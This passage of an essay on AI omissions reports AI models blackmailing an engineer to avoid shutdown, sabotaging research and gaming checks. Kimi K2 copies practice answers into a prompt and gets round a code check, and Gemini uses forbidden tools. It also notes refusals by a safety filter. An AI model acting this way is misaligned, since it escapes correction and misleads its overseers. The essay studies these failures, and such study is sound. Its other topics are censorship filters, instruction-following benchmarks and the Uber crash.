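Here the model had at least represented the subject that its answer left out. Counting keywords is a rough method, since an answer can discuss a protest without using the word. Qiu and colleagues therefore also had V3 write an answer from each trace, to see what the trace might otherwise have led to. R1's answers lacked words such as "government" and "transparency" more often than V3's did. But V3 has a different style and some of the same reticence, so its answers don't reliably show what R1 would have written. It's also possible that the model left nothing out, because Qiu and colleagues couldn't find out whether DeepSeek's software filters or alters anything between the trace and the answer.

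### Who refrains when a filter removes the answer?

A few of the failures that Qiu and colleagues recorded contained no answer. Eight replies were blank, and in four other cases DeepSeek's interface rejected the prompt with the message "Content Exists Risk". Software around the model can produce such a rejection without the model's involvement.

When a filter stops a user's question before it reaches the model, the model hasn't refrained from answering, because it never represents the question. Similarly, a reporter hasn't refrained from writing a story that the editor never assigned. If a filter instead deletes the model's answer, the model has still answered, just as a reporter whose story is pulled has still written it. The user sees the same blank screen in both cases, and would be wrong to credit the model with restraint or to blame it for evasion.

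A filter that blocks answers containing banned words doesn't refrain, because it represents neither the answer nor a reason for withholding it. A second language model that judges whether to release each answer could represent both. It would then be refraining from passing on an answer, rather than from answering, which is the first model's task.

The claim that the system as a whole refrained is more appealing, but the system's parts may not share anything that resembles a decision. People do say that a newspaper decided not to run a story, and a system that writes an answer and then deletes it has represented the option in full. When an editor pulls a story, though, the reporters find out and plan accordingly, whereas a model may receive no sign that its last answer was deleted. If the user asks again, it may write the same answer, and if the user asks why it kept silent, it may truthfully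 reply that it didn't. Ascribing an intention to the whole system becomes more plausible if the filter's output goes back into the model's context and affects what the model does next.

When a simple filter blocks a question, the company is the best candidate for the agent that refrains. Its staff never considered that question, but a standing policy, like Clarke's resolution not to smoke, can cover occasions that nobody thinks about. Qiu and colleagues note that Chinese regulations require AI services to conform to state ideology and bar politically sensitive content. A company that keeps its model from answering under this legal pressure is still refraining.

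Training spreads responsibility for a refusal more widely than a filter does. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted in copies that people ran on their own computers, so it didn't depend on a filter at DeepSeek. They define "local censorship" partly by the policies or intentions of the model's owner, so the term itself implies that the company intended the behaviour. But they studied only the model's behaviour and had no record of what DeepSeek told its engineers to do. If DeepSeek had firmly intended its models to avoid the censored subjects, it would also have had some reason to stop its six distilled models from discussing them, and it evidently didn't.

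A model's refusals can also persist after its developer stops intending them. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to answer politically sensitive questions. Rager and colleagues still found refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in a compressed copy of the retrained model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory. DeepSeek may have intended such refusals, but Perplexity had tried to remove them. A developer's intention explains the refusals that the developer wanted, but it can't make a leftover of training intentional, just as the developers' wish for the CoinRun agent to reach the coin doesn't explain why it ran past.

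### Teaching the reasons or only the cases

If refusals ought to respond to reasons, developers could try training models on the reasons. Anthropic has compared this with training on examples of the right behaviour, which here mostly meant not doing something. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did such things in 22% of trials.

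The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an added instruction, for example to respect established rules and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved properly in both sets, but in the new set it was more likely to discuss its values, whereas in the first it had often simply ignored the chance to misbehave. Training on the new set reduced the rate to about 3%.

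The original and new examples differ much like mere non-performance and refraining. Many of the original examples showed an assistant doing its work without mentioning an opportunity for blackmail. More of the new ones showed an assistant considering the option and rejecting it for a reason. The model learned far more about what not to do from the second kind.

The most efficient training used examples in which the user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting round oversight, and the assistant gave advice. The table gives approximate figures for Claude Sonnet 4, with training text measured in tokens.

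| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas, assistant behaves properly | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas, assistant also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| Dilemmas, assistant also discusses its values | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical problems | 3 million | 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 3 million | 19% |

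In the rewriting step, Claude revised each piece of advice to agree more closely with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Leaving this step out removed most of the benefit, so the benefit depended largely on the quality of the advice, not merely on its being about ethics.

Training on advice also had wider effects than training on the dilemmas. In separate automated audits covering other situations, the model trained on advice did best, while training on the dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar with documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs. The stories included the characters' reasons for acting as they did. Although the stories weren't about blackmail, the combination cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments.

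A person who understands why blackmail is wrong doesn't need to learn it again when given an email account, but Claude 4 apparently needed something like this. Nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour was in ordinary chats, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why it misbehaved when it had tools. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The reasons against sabotaging research don't change with the AI's name, so part of Sonnet 4's good behaviour must have depended on the name rather than on those reasons.

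After the model is trained on advice, its responses to the dilemmas look like clear cases of refraining. In one published example, it learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It considers five options, including blackmail, and accepts the shutdown. It writes that blackmail would be manipulative and would put its own survival ahead of proper behaviour. This response appears to meet most of the conditions for refraining, since the model names the option, rejects it and gives a reason.

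The advice examples contained no blackmail by an AI and no tools, but they still changed what the model did with its tools. Style alone would struggle to explain this, so something more general must have carried over from training, even if it was only a stronger tendency to think about ethics when a situation called for it. A less generous reading is that the model just learned to write in the style of its training examples, since the training used visible explanations, with separate reasoning traces switched off. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

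Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more sober assessment on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which also found poor generalisation when the training consisted of cases. But it suggests that teaching the reasons hasn't solved the problem in general, and Lindsey had several more months of experience with Anthropic's models to draw on.

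Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures that researchers already knew how to measure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These further tests show that a fix for deception can still work in new conversations about deception, but not that the model has grasped a reason that would also keep it from, say, destroying records.

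How widely a disposition generalises is good evidence about whether it follows a reason, but we also have to look at where it stops, because a model that refuses everything generalises perfectly. Kutasov and colleagues' dilemmas counted only misbehaviour, so a model that had learned to do nothing whenever a scenario became dramatic would have scored just as well as one that understood what was wrong with blackmail. The example with Kyle suggests a better test. One of the five options was to tell the company's leadership about the affair, and the model rejected it on the grounds that the affair was gossip with no bearing on the decision to shut the model down. Suppose Kyle were instead having the affair with a salesperson for the system that will replace the model, which would make it a conflict of interest that the leadership ought to hear about. If the model still kept quiet, the reason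 it gave in the original case probably wasn't why it refrained.

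## When is a missing action an oversight?

If the model kept quiet about Kyle's conflict of interest, it might not have refrained from anything. It might just have missed that the affair now mattered. People miss things like this all the time, and Clarke gives five conditions that are together enough for a person to unwittingly omit to do something at a particular time:

1. She ought to do it then.
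2. She has the ability and the opportunity to do it.
3. She believes that she can.
4. She does not do it.
5. She is not aware that she is not doing it.

Clarke's conditions for refraining and for unwitting omission both include ability and belief. Refraining also involves an intention not to act, while an unwitting omission involves a duty to act and a person who is unaware that she isn't acting. Clarke does not claim that his conditions for unwitting omission cover every case. For example, a person can unwittingly omit something she meant to do but had no duty to do.

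In one of his examples, someone has a policy of leaving the pool pump running on freezing nights. One night they know it is freezing but forget about the pump, which is a lapse. Another night they never notice the cold, which is a representational gap. A note by the switch might prevent the lapse, but they would need a thermometer to prevent the gap.

### What can a model believe, or be unaware of?

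Three of the conditions are easy to check for the assistant that tidied the shared folder. The user asked it to delete last year's customer records, it had a tool for deleting them, and the records are still there. Belief and awareness are harder to apply to a machine.

Clarke mentions in a note that the belief condition may be too strong, and that it might be enough that the person does not believe she is unable to act. The change makes little difference for people, but almost any machine would meet the weaker condition. A vending machine that takes a coin and drops nothing has no beliefs about its abilities, so it does not believe that it is unable to deliver. It is also unaware of its failure. Yet we would call this a malfunction rather than an oversight.

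For machines, it seems better to keep the stronger condition and to understand belief functionally, by what the system's behaviour depends on. The assistant believes that it can delete files if it would call the deletion tool when reminded and would stop trying if the developer took the tool away. An assistant that wrongly treated the tool as unavailable would also leave the records in place, but its mistake would be about its own abilities, and it might know that the records were still there.

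Awareness must also be defined functionally. If it meant conscious experience, and models have none, then every model would be unaware of everything it left undone, and the condition could not separate oversights from decisions. When Clarke drives past the shop, he still has the information that he promised to buy milk, and he could tell his wife at once if she rang to ask. He is unaware of the promise because that information is not affecting what he thinks or does.

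An assistant told to delete some records may still have the instruction in its context and be able to quote it if the user asks. It is still unaware of leaving the job undone if nothing it is currently computing marks the job as unfinished in a way that could lead it to act, object or mention it. A vending machine cannot be unaware in this sense, because it could never keep track of an unfinished job.

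### How an instruction can have no effect

The simplest representational gap occurs when an instruction never reaches the model, as when the software cuts the page short. But a model can also receive an instruction without working out what it calls for. Suppose the page says to delete "last year's accounts", and the customer records are in a folder called "CRM export". The model may process every word and still not represent those files as something to delete. Similarly, a model can fail to refuse a request because it has not recognised that it should decline.

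In a lapse, the model has registered what the instruction calls for, but the instruction fails to affect the output when it matters. Each attention head's weights over earlier tokens add up to one, so the instruction competes for attention with everything else in the context. The information that gets through must then raise a suitable token's score enough for that token to be selected.

Suppose the user wants the answer to end with "Any questions?" After the last paragraph, the two leading candidates for the next token are the word "Any" and the marker that ends the response. Without the instruction, the marker's score would be 3 points higher. The instruction adds 2 points to "Any", which leaves the marker ahead by 1. The model converts scores to probabilities exponentially, so the marker's probability is *e*/(1 + *e*), or about 73%. If the model picks the marker, the response ends without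 the question. The user then sees the same answer as if the model had never read the instruction, even though the instruction made "Any" more likely.

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found that models are especially likely to miss instructions of this kind. Mittal gave three older models prompts that contained a formatting instruction, then added other tasks to be done in the same answer. With five arithmetic problems added, the share of answers that followed the instruction fell from 86% to 67% for o4-mini, from 89% to 72% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 89% to 70% for Llama-3.3-70B. A single added problem cut DeepSeek's compliance with a required ending by 50 percentage points. Compliance with bans on particular words hardly fell, unlike compliance with the ban on bullet points in Gamage's much longer conversations. Each type of instruction had only six prompts, so these comparisons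 are rough.

When Mittal put the instruction under a prominent heading and added a reminder at the end, compliance with five problems rose to between 93% and 100%. This suggests that the models could follow the instructions but had lost track of them. However, the prompts with reminders also left out the task that originally accompanied the instruction, such as writing an essay. The models had less to do, so the reminder may explain only part of the increase.

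### Counting dropped instructions

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, measured how many instructions 20 models dropped as the list grew. They asked for a business report that included up to 500 particular words. When they required 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them. Models also tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. According to Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, this bias peaked at 150 to 200 instructions and faded at the highest numbers, where most errors were words that the model had left out altogether.

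Those results are now out of date. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list to find their limits.

| Model | Words included | What else went wrong on long lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% of up to 5,000, with one dip | Sometimes stopped and explained that the full report was impractical |
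| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly all of up to 5,000 | Spent its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About half of 5,000 | Refused, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Just over half of 2,000 | Nothing notable; it left words out |

Counting missing words does not show whether a model overlooked them. DeepSeek's missing words look like oversights. GPT-5.5 was evidently aware that words were missing, since it explained that it could not produce the full report. If a filter blocks the request, every word is missing, but the model has not overlooked any of them.

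Instructions to include a word are also unusually easy to follow, because a single mention anywhere is enough. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on mixtures of up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a letter, writing an exact number of paragraphs and keeping every word short. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all its constraints less than half the time when given seven. With eight constraints, the models on average met any given constraint 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time.

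Part of the reason is that small failure rates compound. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so a model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time will follow all ten in about 60% of its answers. With 80 instructions, the figure is below 2%. This helps explain why Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found that the share of fully compliant answers fell to zero by 80 rules for all five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.

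Many of these failures are not omissions in Clarke's sense. If the user asks for 50 words and the model writes 48, it has processed the instruction but carried it out badly. Vasileva found that performance fell fastest on the constraints that models often came close to meeting but missed.

A model may also omit an action because it is unable to perform it, in which case the omission is not an oversight. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, kept to a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when it was the only instruction. With five other instructions, they did so 20% and 2% of the time. A waiter who can carry any one of twelve plates, but not all twelve at once, has not overlooked the plate he leaves behind. The models may have been unable to keep to the limit while following the other five instructions.

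Kutomanov's own experiment comes closer to isolating lapses. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, an older model, a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. Each occurrence of a listed word was a separate test, so a model that applied a rule in one line and missed it in a later one had shown that it registered the rule and could follow it. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when the text was densest with words to replace.

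### Slips and vigilance

People have lapses even with a single instruction. *Slips* (Amaya, 2013) discusses mistakes in which people fail to do what they intend, even though they haven't changed their minds and have the necessary knowledge and skill. Someone who plans to stop at the shop but drives straight home out of habit has made a typical slip. A model can fail to follow the instruction to end with a question for a similar reason. It has to depart from its usual way of finishing at one particular moment, long after reading the instruction.

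But a person who forgets the milk usually has no reminder in front of him. The model has the instruction in its context the whole time, so it is more like a shopper who buys everything except the fourth item on the list in her hand. We would probably judge her more harshly than Clarke, since she only had to look at the list.

Murray and Vargas (2020) argue in *Vigilance and Control* that people can be to blame for unwitting omissions because many of these are failures of appropriate vigilance, which is a form of self-control. A vigilant person keeps important matters in mind, or arranges for them to come to mind when she needs them. Nobody can be vigilant about everything, so how much vigilance is appropriate depends partly on what is at stake. A parent should hardly look away from a child in a swimming pool, but may reasonably forget to return a library book.

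Like a vigilant person, an AI assistant can list its tasks before it starts and check its work against the list before it finishes. In Vasileva's experiments, planning before writing did not raise the number of constraints that models could reliably meet, and correcting their own answers afterwards raised it by only one or two. The result for planning fits the finding that models often fail in carrying out an instruction, since putting "count to 50" on a list does not make the counting more accurate. A list might help more with a forgotten deletion.

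### Noticing what isn't there

To catch its own oversight, a system has to notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asking which lines were gone. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to code. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2 on a scale where 100 means finding every missing line and naming no others. It scored 95.4 on numbers but 30.9 on code.

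The models found added lines far more easily than missing ones. When the researchers added lines from *Harry Potter*, three of the models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. Their scores were 56.9% lower on average when they had to find omissions. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention works by picking out tokens, and a missing line leaves no token to pick out. To test this, they put a marker in each gap, and scores rose by 35.7% on average. That supports their explanation, but a marker also shows exactly where the gap is, which would help a person too.

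All these models are from 2025 or earlier. The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had 2025 models at the top in June 2026, so it doesn't show how well current models would do.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a harder and more realistic task. Many doctors use AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which a second model may then check. The researchers built pairs of notes that differed in a single error and measured how often eight designs of AI judge gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. The judges' rates ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. In an earlier study that the paper cites, doctors caught omissions about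 as often as other errors, so omissions do not seem to be inherently harder for a reviewer to catch.

Rewording the judge's instructions or taking a vote among several judgements did not solve the problem. The model did better when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but both versions of this method still missed most omissions. One caught 36.9% of the flawed notes and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the sound ones. The other caught 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms.

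A list helps because it replaces a vague question about what is missing with questions about named facts, which models can be very good at answering. Eliav asked models 5,760 questions about facts that a long invented text never mentioned, and they never made up an answer. For the folder assistant, "Did you delete the customer records?" is therefore likely to work better than "Did you miss anything?" But the user or the assistant must think of the deletion before asking about it.

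### Advice and findings left out

Omissions can be dangerous in medicine. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) adapted 100 cases from questions that doctors had sent to specialists. A panel of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how much good or harm they would do. The researchers compared these ratings with the advice of 24 AI systems, in tests that ran into 2026. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing at all.

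More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where a system left out something that the physicians thought the patient needed. These were not necessarily oversights. Wu and colleagues report that their automatic grader often counted advice as missing if a response only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a system may not have treated as part of its task. Prompts that encouraged completeness improved the general-purpose models, so these models were evidently able to give some of the missing advice.

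The researchers also had 101 doctors manage the cases, sometimes with help from GPT-5.4. The doctors often left out good advice the model had given them. The scoring treats these omissions the same as advice nobody thought of, but a doctor who read a suggestion and left it out may have considered and rejected it.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) uses a design that rules out one kind of representational gap. The design was inspired by experiments in which people busy counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each showing a small lung lump (a nodule) and a life-threatening problem such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, four models mentioned the life-threatening problem almost every time. When asked only for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned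 the problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

The models were therefore able to recognise the danger in the same description. It is less clear what happened when they left the finding out. A model might have missed it because its task directed attention elsewhere, which would make the omission an oversight. Or it might have noticed the finding and left it out as irrelevant to the request. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in most cases, which shows that a narrow request need not keep a model from noticing the danger. In one response, it called the finding something it couldn't "ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request".

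As a remedy, Shin had a second model look for anything important the report had omitted. In 24 cases, it recovered every finding GPT-4o mini had left out. It also raised an alert in 12% of cases that contained no hidden danger. The second model had no nodule to focus on, so it could succeed whether the first model had overlooked the danger or dismissed it.

### The crash in Tempe

Unlike Shin's models, the software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg lacked concepts it needed. The car, which Uber was developing to drive itself, hit her on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software registered and did in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

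| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | An object, classed as a vehicle | Drove on |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | An object, classed by turns as "other" and as a vehicle, either still or moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, at first still and then moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer around it |
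| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path and a likely collision | Held back from braking |
| 0.2 | A collision it could no longer avoid | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

For more than four seconds, the main problem was a representational gap. The sensors had detected Herzberg, but the software never classed her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. So it represented an object, but not that a person was walking into the car's path, which was the reason to brake.

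The last 1.2 seconds were different because the software had detected the danger. It did not brake immediately because Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking. They were worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The engineers had also designed the car not to brake at full force if this would reduce the impact but not prevent the collision, so after the delay it only began to slow down.

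Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash and found that its system would have prevented 17 of them. In the other three, it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour, compared with about 39 in the actual crash.

During the delay, the software had already detected the impending collision and was functionally aware of it, so at most part of the sequence counts as overlooking a pedestrian. It was not clearly refraining from braking either, since a fixed timer prevented it from braking whatever the hazard was. The engineers had made the relevant decision months or years earlier, and their policy covered this occasion although none of them had Herzberg in mind. They may have overlooked people crossing outside crosswalks or postponed a difficult problem, but the software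 would have had the same gap in either case.

The operator failed to stay vigilant. Her job was to watch the road, but she had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

### Who should have noticed?

A person can be negligent without intending harm. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and it often means not noticing what one should have noticed. The operator fits this description well. The NTSB identified her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

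Whether software could be negligent depends partly on what makes someone responsible for forgetting. *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry* (Clarke, 2011) describes a widely held view that this responsibility must trace back to something the person did earlier. On this view, someone who forgets to get milk is responsible for forgetting only if he is responsible for an earlier action that led him to be thinking about something else at the time. A language model is unlikely to meet this standard, because its lapses trace back to training it didn't choose and to whatever its users and developers put in its context.

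Clarke doubts that the tracing is always necessary. He suggests that he might be directly responsible for not buying the milk if nothing improper made him forget, he still had the power to intend to buy it, and he could have bought it if he had intended to. If the shop had run out, he would not be responsible for failing to buy milk, though he might be for failing to try. A model that follows an instruction as soon as someone reminds it seems to meet functional versions of these conditions. But Clarke offers them only as an account of the control that responsibility requires, so meeting them would not make a model the kind of thing that anyone can reasonably blame.

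There is still reason to ask what a system should have noticed. If we say that a competent assistant would have noticed the instruction about the records, we identify a fault without implying that the assistant is wicked, and the developer can see what to improve. We also distinguish the lapse from the case of the cut-off page, where no assistant could have done better.

It is harder to say how high the standard should be. If the standard were a system's own past performance, a 2025 model that normally dropped a third of 500 instructions would meet it by dropping a third again. Nelkin and Rickless's objection to Clarke's standard for people applies here too. If the standard were the performance of the best available model, the same result would have been acceptable in 2025 and negligent a year later. That may be reasonable for a product, since we expect newer cars to have better brakes, but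 it is an odd way to judge an agent.

The stronger objection is that blame for negligence is a demand to take more care. A man who forgets the milk can feel bad about it, apologise to his wife and put a note on the dashboard next time. Most models cannot carry a resolution from one task to the next, because their parameters stay the same. An assistant with a lasting memory could store a note to check for deletions, and if its behaviour improved, that would meet the practical part of the demand. It is much harder to say whether anything in the assistant would correspond to accepting that it had let someone down.

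The usual standard is easier to apply to the makers of a system. They can measure how often an assistant misses instructions and add a check before it reports that it has finished, without having to foresee which instruction it will miss in which folder. Uber's engineers had an even clearer task, since anyone who drives knows that people cross roads away from crosswalks.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a rough test for such cases in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A party that leaves out a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. Suppose a tool for assessing nodules omits a dangerous finding in one scan in 1,000, and each omission does $500,000 of harm. The expected harm is $500 per scan. A second model like Shin's might cost a few cents to run. If it raised false alerts on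 12% of scans and each took $100 of a doctor's time, that would add $12 per scan. Leaving out the second model would be negligent by a wide margin.

The makers can fairly defend themselves in some cases. The user may have given the assistant 500 rules when ten would have done, or may have ignored a warning to check its work. Any precaution also has drawbacks, as Uber's engineers feared when they delayed the brakes, and a disaster can make a reasonable compromise look careless. These arguments concern whether the makers weighed the risks properly, not whether they should have noticed them. If a company has measured how often its assistant drops instructions and decides against adding a check, it has left out the check on purpose, even if the assistant leaves the records undeleted unwittingly.

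## How could an observer tell deliberate inaction from an oversight?

A company that decides against a safety check usually leaves a record of the decision, such as an email or meeting minutes. When an AI assistant doesn't delete customer records, the undeleted records may be the only evidence. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action* explains that when someone decides for herself not to act, no outside signal prompts the decision and no behaviour follows, so researchers don't know when to look for it in the brain.

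That study also separates early decisions not to act from late ones. In an early decision, the person never starts preparing the action, like the woman who looks at the chocolates with her arms at her sides. In a late one, she is about to move her hand and stops. Psychologists have mostly studied late decisions because those at least involve a prepared action to cancel.

### Cancelling a key press

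In *To do or not to do*, Brass and Haggard (2007) found a way to time decisions not to act. Fifteen people pressed a key whenever they chose while a scanner tracked changes in blood flow in their brains. On some trials, which they also chose, they prepared to press and then stopped at the last moment. On average, they held back 45.5% of the time. They watched a clock and reported when they had felt the urge to press, even if they had then held back. The researchers could therefore use the time of the urge to compare trials with and without a key press.

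An area of the fronto-median cortex, on the brain's midline above the eyes, was more active when people cancelled a button press than when they completed it. According to the Society for Neuroscience press release *Area Responsible for ‘Self-Control’ Found in the Human Brain* (2007), the difference was greatest in the people who cancelled most often. Brass and Haggard suggested that this area may be where the brain settles whether to act.

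The result doesn't show how to recognise an oversight, because Brass and Haggard compared cancelling with pressing and had no trials on which people forgot to press. This kind of scan is also too slow to show whether the activity came before or after the moment of cancelling, so the activity could reflect frustration at not finishing the movement.

Later experiments gave people something closer to a free choice. Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, showed 24 people a marble rolling down a ramp. If it turned green, they had to press a button quickly to stop it. If it stayed white, they could stop it or let it roll, and they let it roll 53% of the time. The frequent green marbles kept people ready to press, so that letting a white one roll would require them to hold back.

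Schel and colleagues did not find Brass and Haggard's area in their main comparison between letting a white marble go and stopping it. The area appeared when few green marbles had come just before, but only under a lenient statistical threshold. Much of the activity during free choices overlapped with activity in a second task, in which a red arrow was the signal to stop. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some people had decided in advance to let the next white marble go. Nothing depended on what people chose, whereas someone who turns down a cigarette gives something up. *Choosing not to act* notes the same limitation in its own version of such a choice.

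*There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) reports an experiment in which people chose between pressing a key at once and briefly delaying. The researchers counted the slower half of each person's free choices as decisions to delay. Electrical activity at the scalp differed between the two groups of trials about a tenth of a second before the cue to choose appeared. But someone whose mind had wandered would also press late. Filevich and colleagues reply that lapses of attention in an earlier study slowed people by about 150 milliseconds, while their own two groups differed by about 600. They also found no such early difference when they told people whether to delay, although wandering attention should have affected those trials too. These are good reasons to think that inattention doesn't explain the average difference, but any single slow press could still have been a lapse.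 The sample was also small, with 13 people.

If the finding holds, it resembles the early signals that predicted a model's tool calls, and like those signals, it does not prove that a decision was already complete.

### Why activity alone doesn't identify a decision

The main objection to reading decisions off brain scans is that it requires reasoning backwards. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* explains that experiments usually put people into a mental state and record the accompanying brain activity. An observer who infers the state from the activity reverses this, which works only if the activity is specific to that state.

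Suppose a pattern of activity appears in 90% of deliberate non-actions and 45% of oversights. If the two are equally common, the probability that a non-action with this pattern is deliberate is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.45), or about 67%. If oversights are four times as common, the probability drops to about 33%.

The frontal area in Brass and Haggard's experiment is not very specific to deciding not to act. *What makes the dorsomedial frontal cortex active during reading the mental states* reviews evidence linking this part of the brain to understanding other people's minds, and reports that a similar region is active when gamblers decide to stop chasing their losses. The gambling result fits Brass and Haggard's proposal, since quitting is also a decision not to go on, but understanding other people is a different kind of task.

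Behaviour can sometimes provide evidence of a cancelled action without a brain scan. *Binding and retrieval of omitted responses in complex response sequences* found that when people had planned a response far enough before leaving it out, they retained a record of the specific response omitted, such as "not left", and not just of having done nothing. Someone who never thought of the left key should have no such record, so this is closer to the evidence an observer needs.

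### Four checks for an AI system

Researchers can also misread an AI system's failure to act. *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)*, a critique of research on scheming (AI systems covertly pursuing goals of their own), describes a study in which a model failed to mention a request. The researchers concluded that deception "can happen spontaneously", although an oversight would have produced the same omission. *Scheming in the wild (2026)*, which looks for scheming in reports of real incidents, instead instructs its automated classifier to assume an ordinary error in unclear cases. This prevents false accusations, but it would also excuse a system that deliberately left something out and gave no sign of doing so.

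Instead of choosing a default, an investigator can often run the AI system through the same situation again with one thing changed. A psychologist can't do this with a person, who would remember the first time. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on investigating why models behave as they do, notes that this requires a saved transcript and a copy of the files as they were. Four changes are particularly useful for investigating a missing action.

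An observer can remind the system of the task. If the system registers the reminder and still leaves the task undone, forgetting can't be the explanation. The forum post describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, had to write a prompt to make an older model better at mathematics in general. Instead, it often copied answers from the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement.

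An observer can remove the suspected reason for not acting and see whether the omission continues. If it does, that reason was not needed for it, though another may have been. Ward and colleagues define intention with a related test, which removes a reason by guaranteeing the outcome. In a case from the same post, Kimi had to add an automatic check to some code and save the change, but the code already contained many errors, which the check blocked. In 13% of runs, Kimi found a way round the check instead of fixing them all, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the errors would be. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, Kimi avoided the work less often. When they described the situation as someone else's and asked what to do, it never recommended leaving the errors. That makes a misunderstanding unlikely and suggests that Kimi left the errors because of the effort.

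An observer can supply information the system may have lacked. If the system still doesn't act, ignorance of that information was not the obstacle. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, had instructions to use only one tool but used others when that tool broke. Once the instructions said what to do if the tool failed, it stopped using the others. Apparently it had been unsure what the rule required, not defying it.

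An observer can use steering, which alters a system's internal representations, to test whether a representation of the unfinished task, or of a reason to leave it unfinished, affects what the system does. If weakening the representation of the reason makes the system finish the task, and equally strong steering in an unrelated direction doesn't, the representation probably contributed to the omission. If weakening it changes nothing, there is less reason to think it did.

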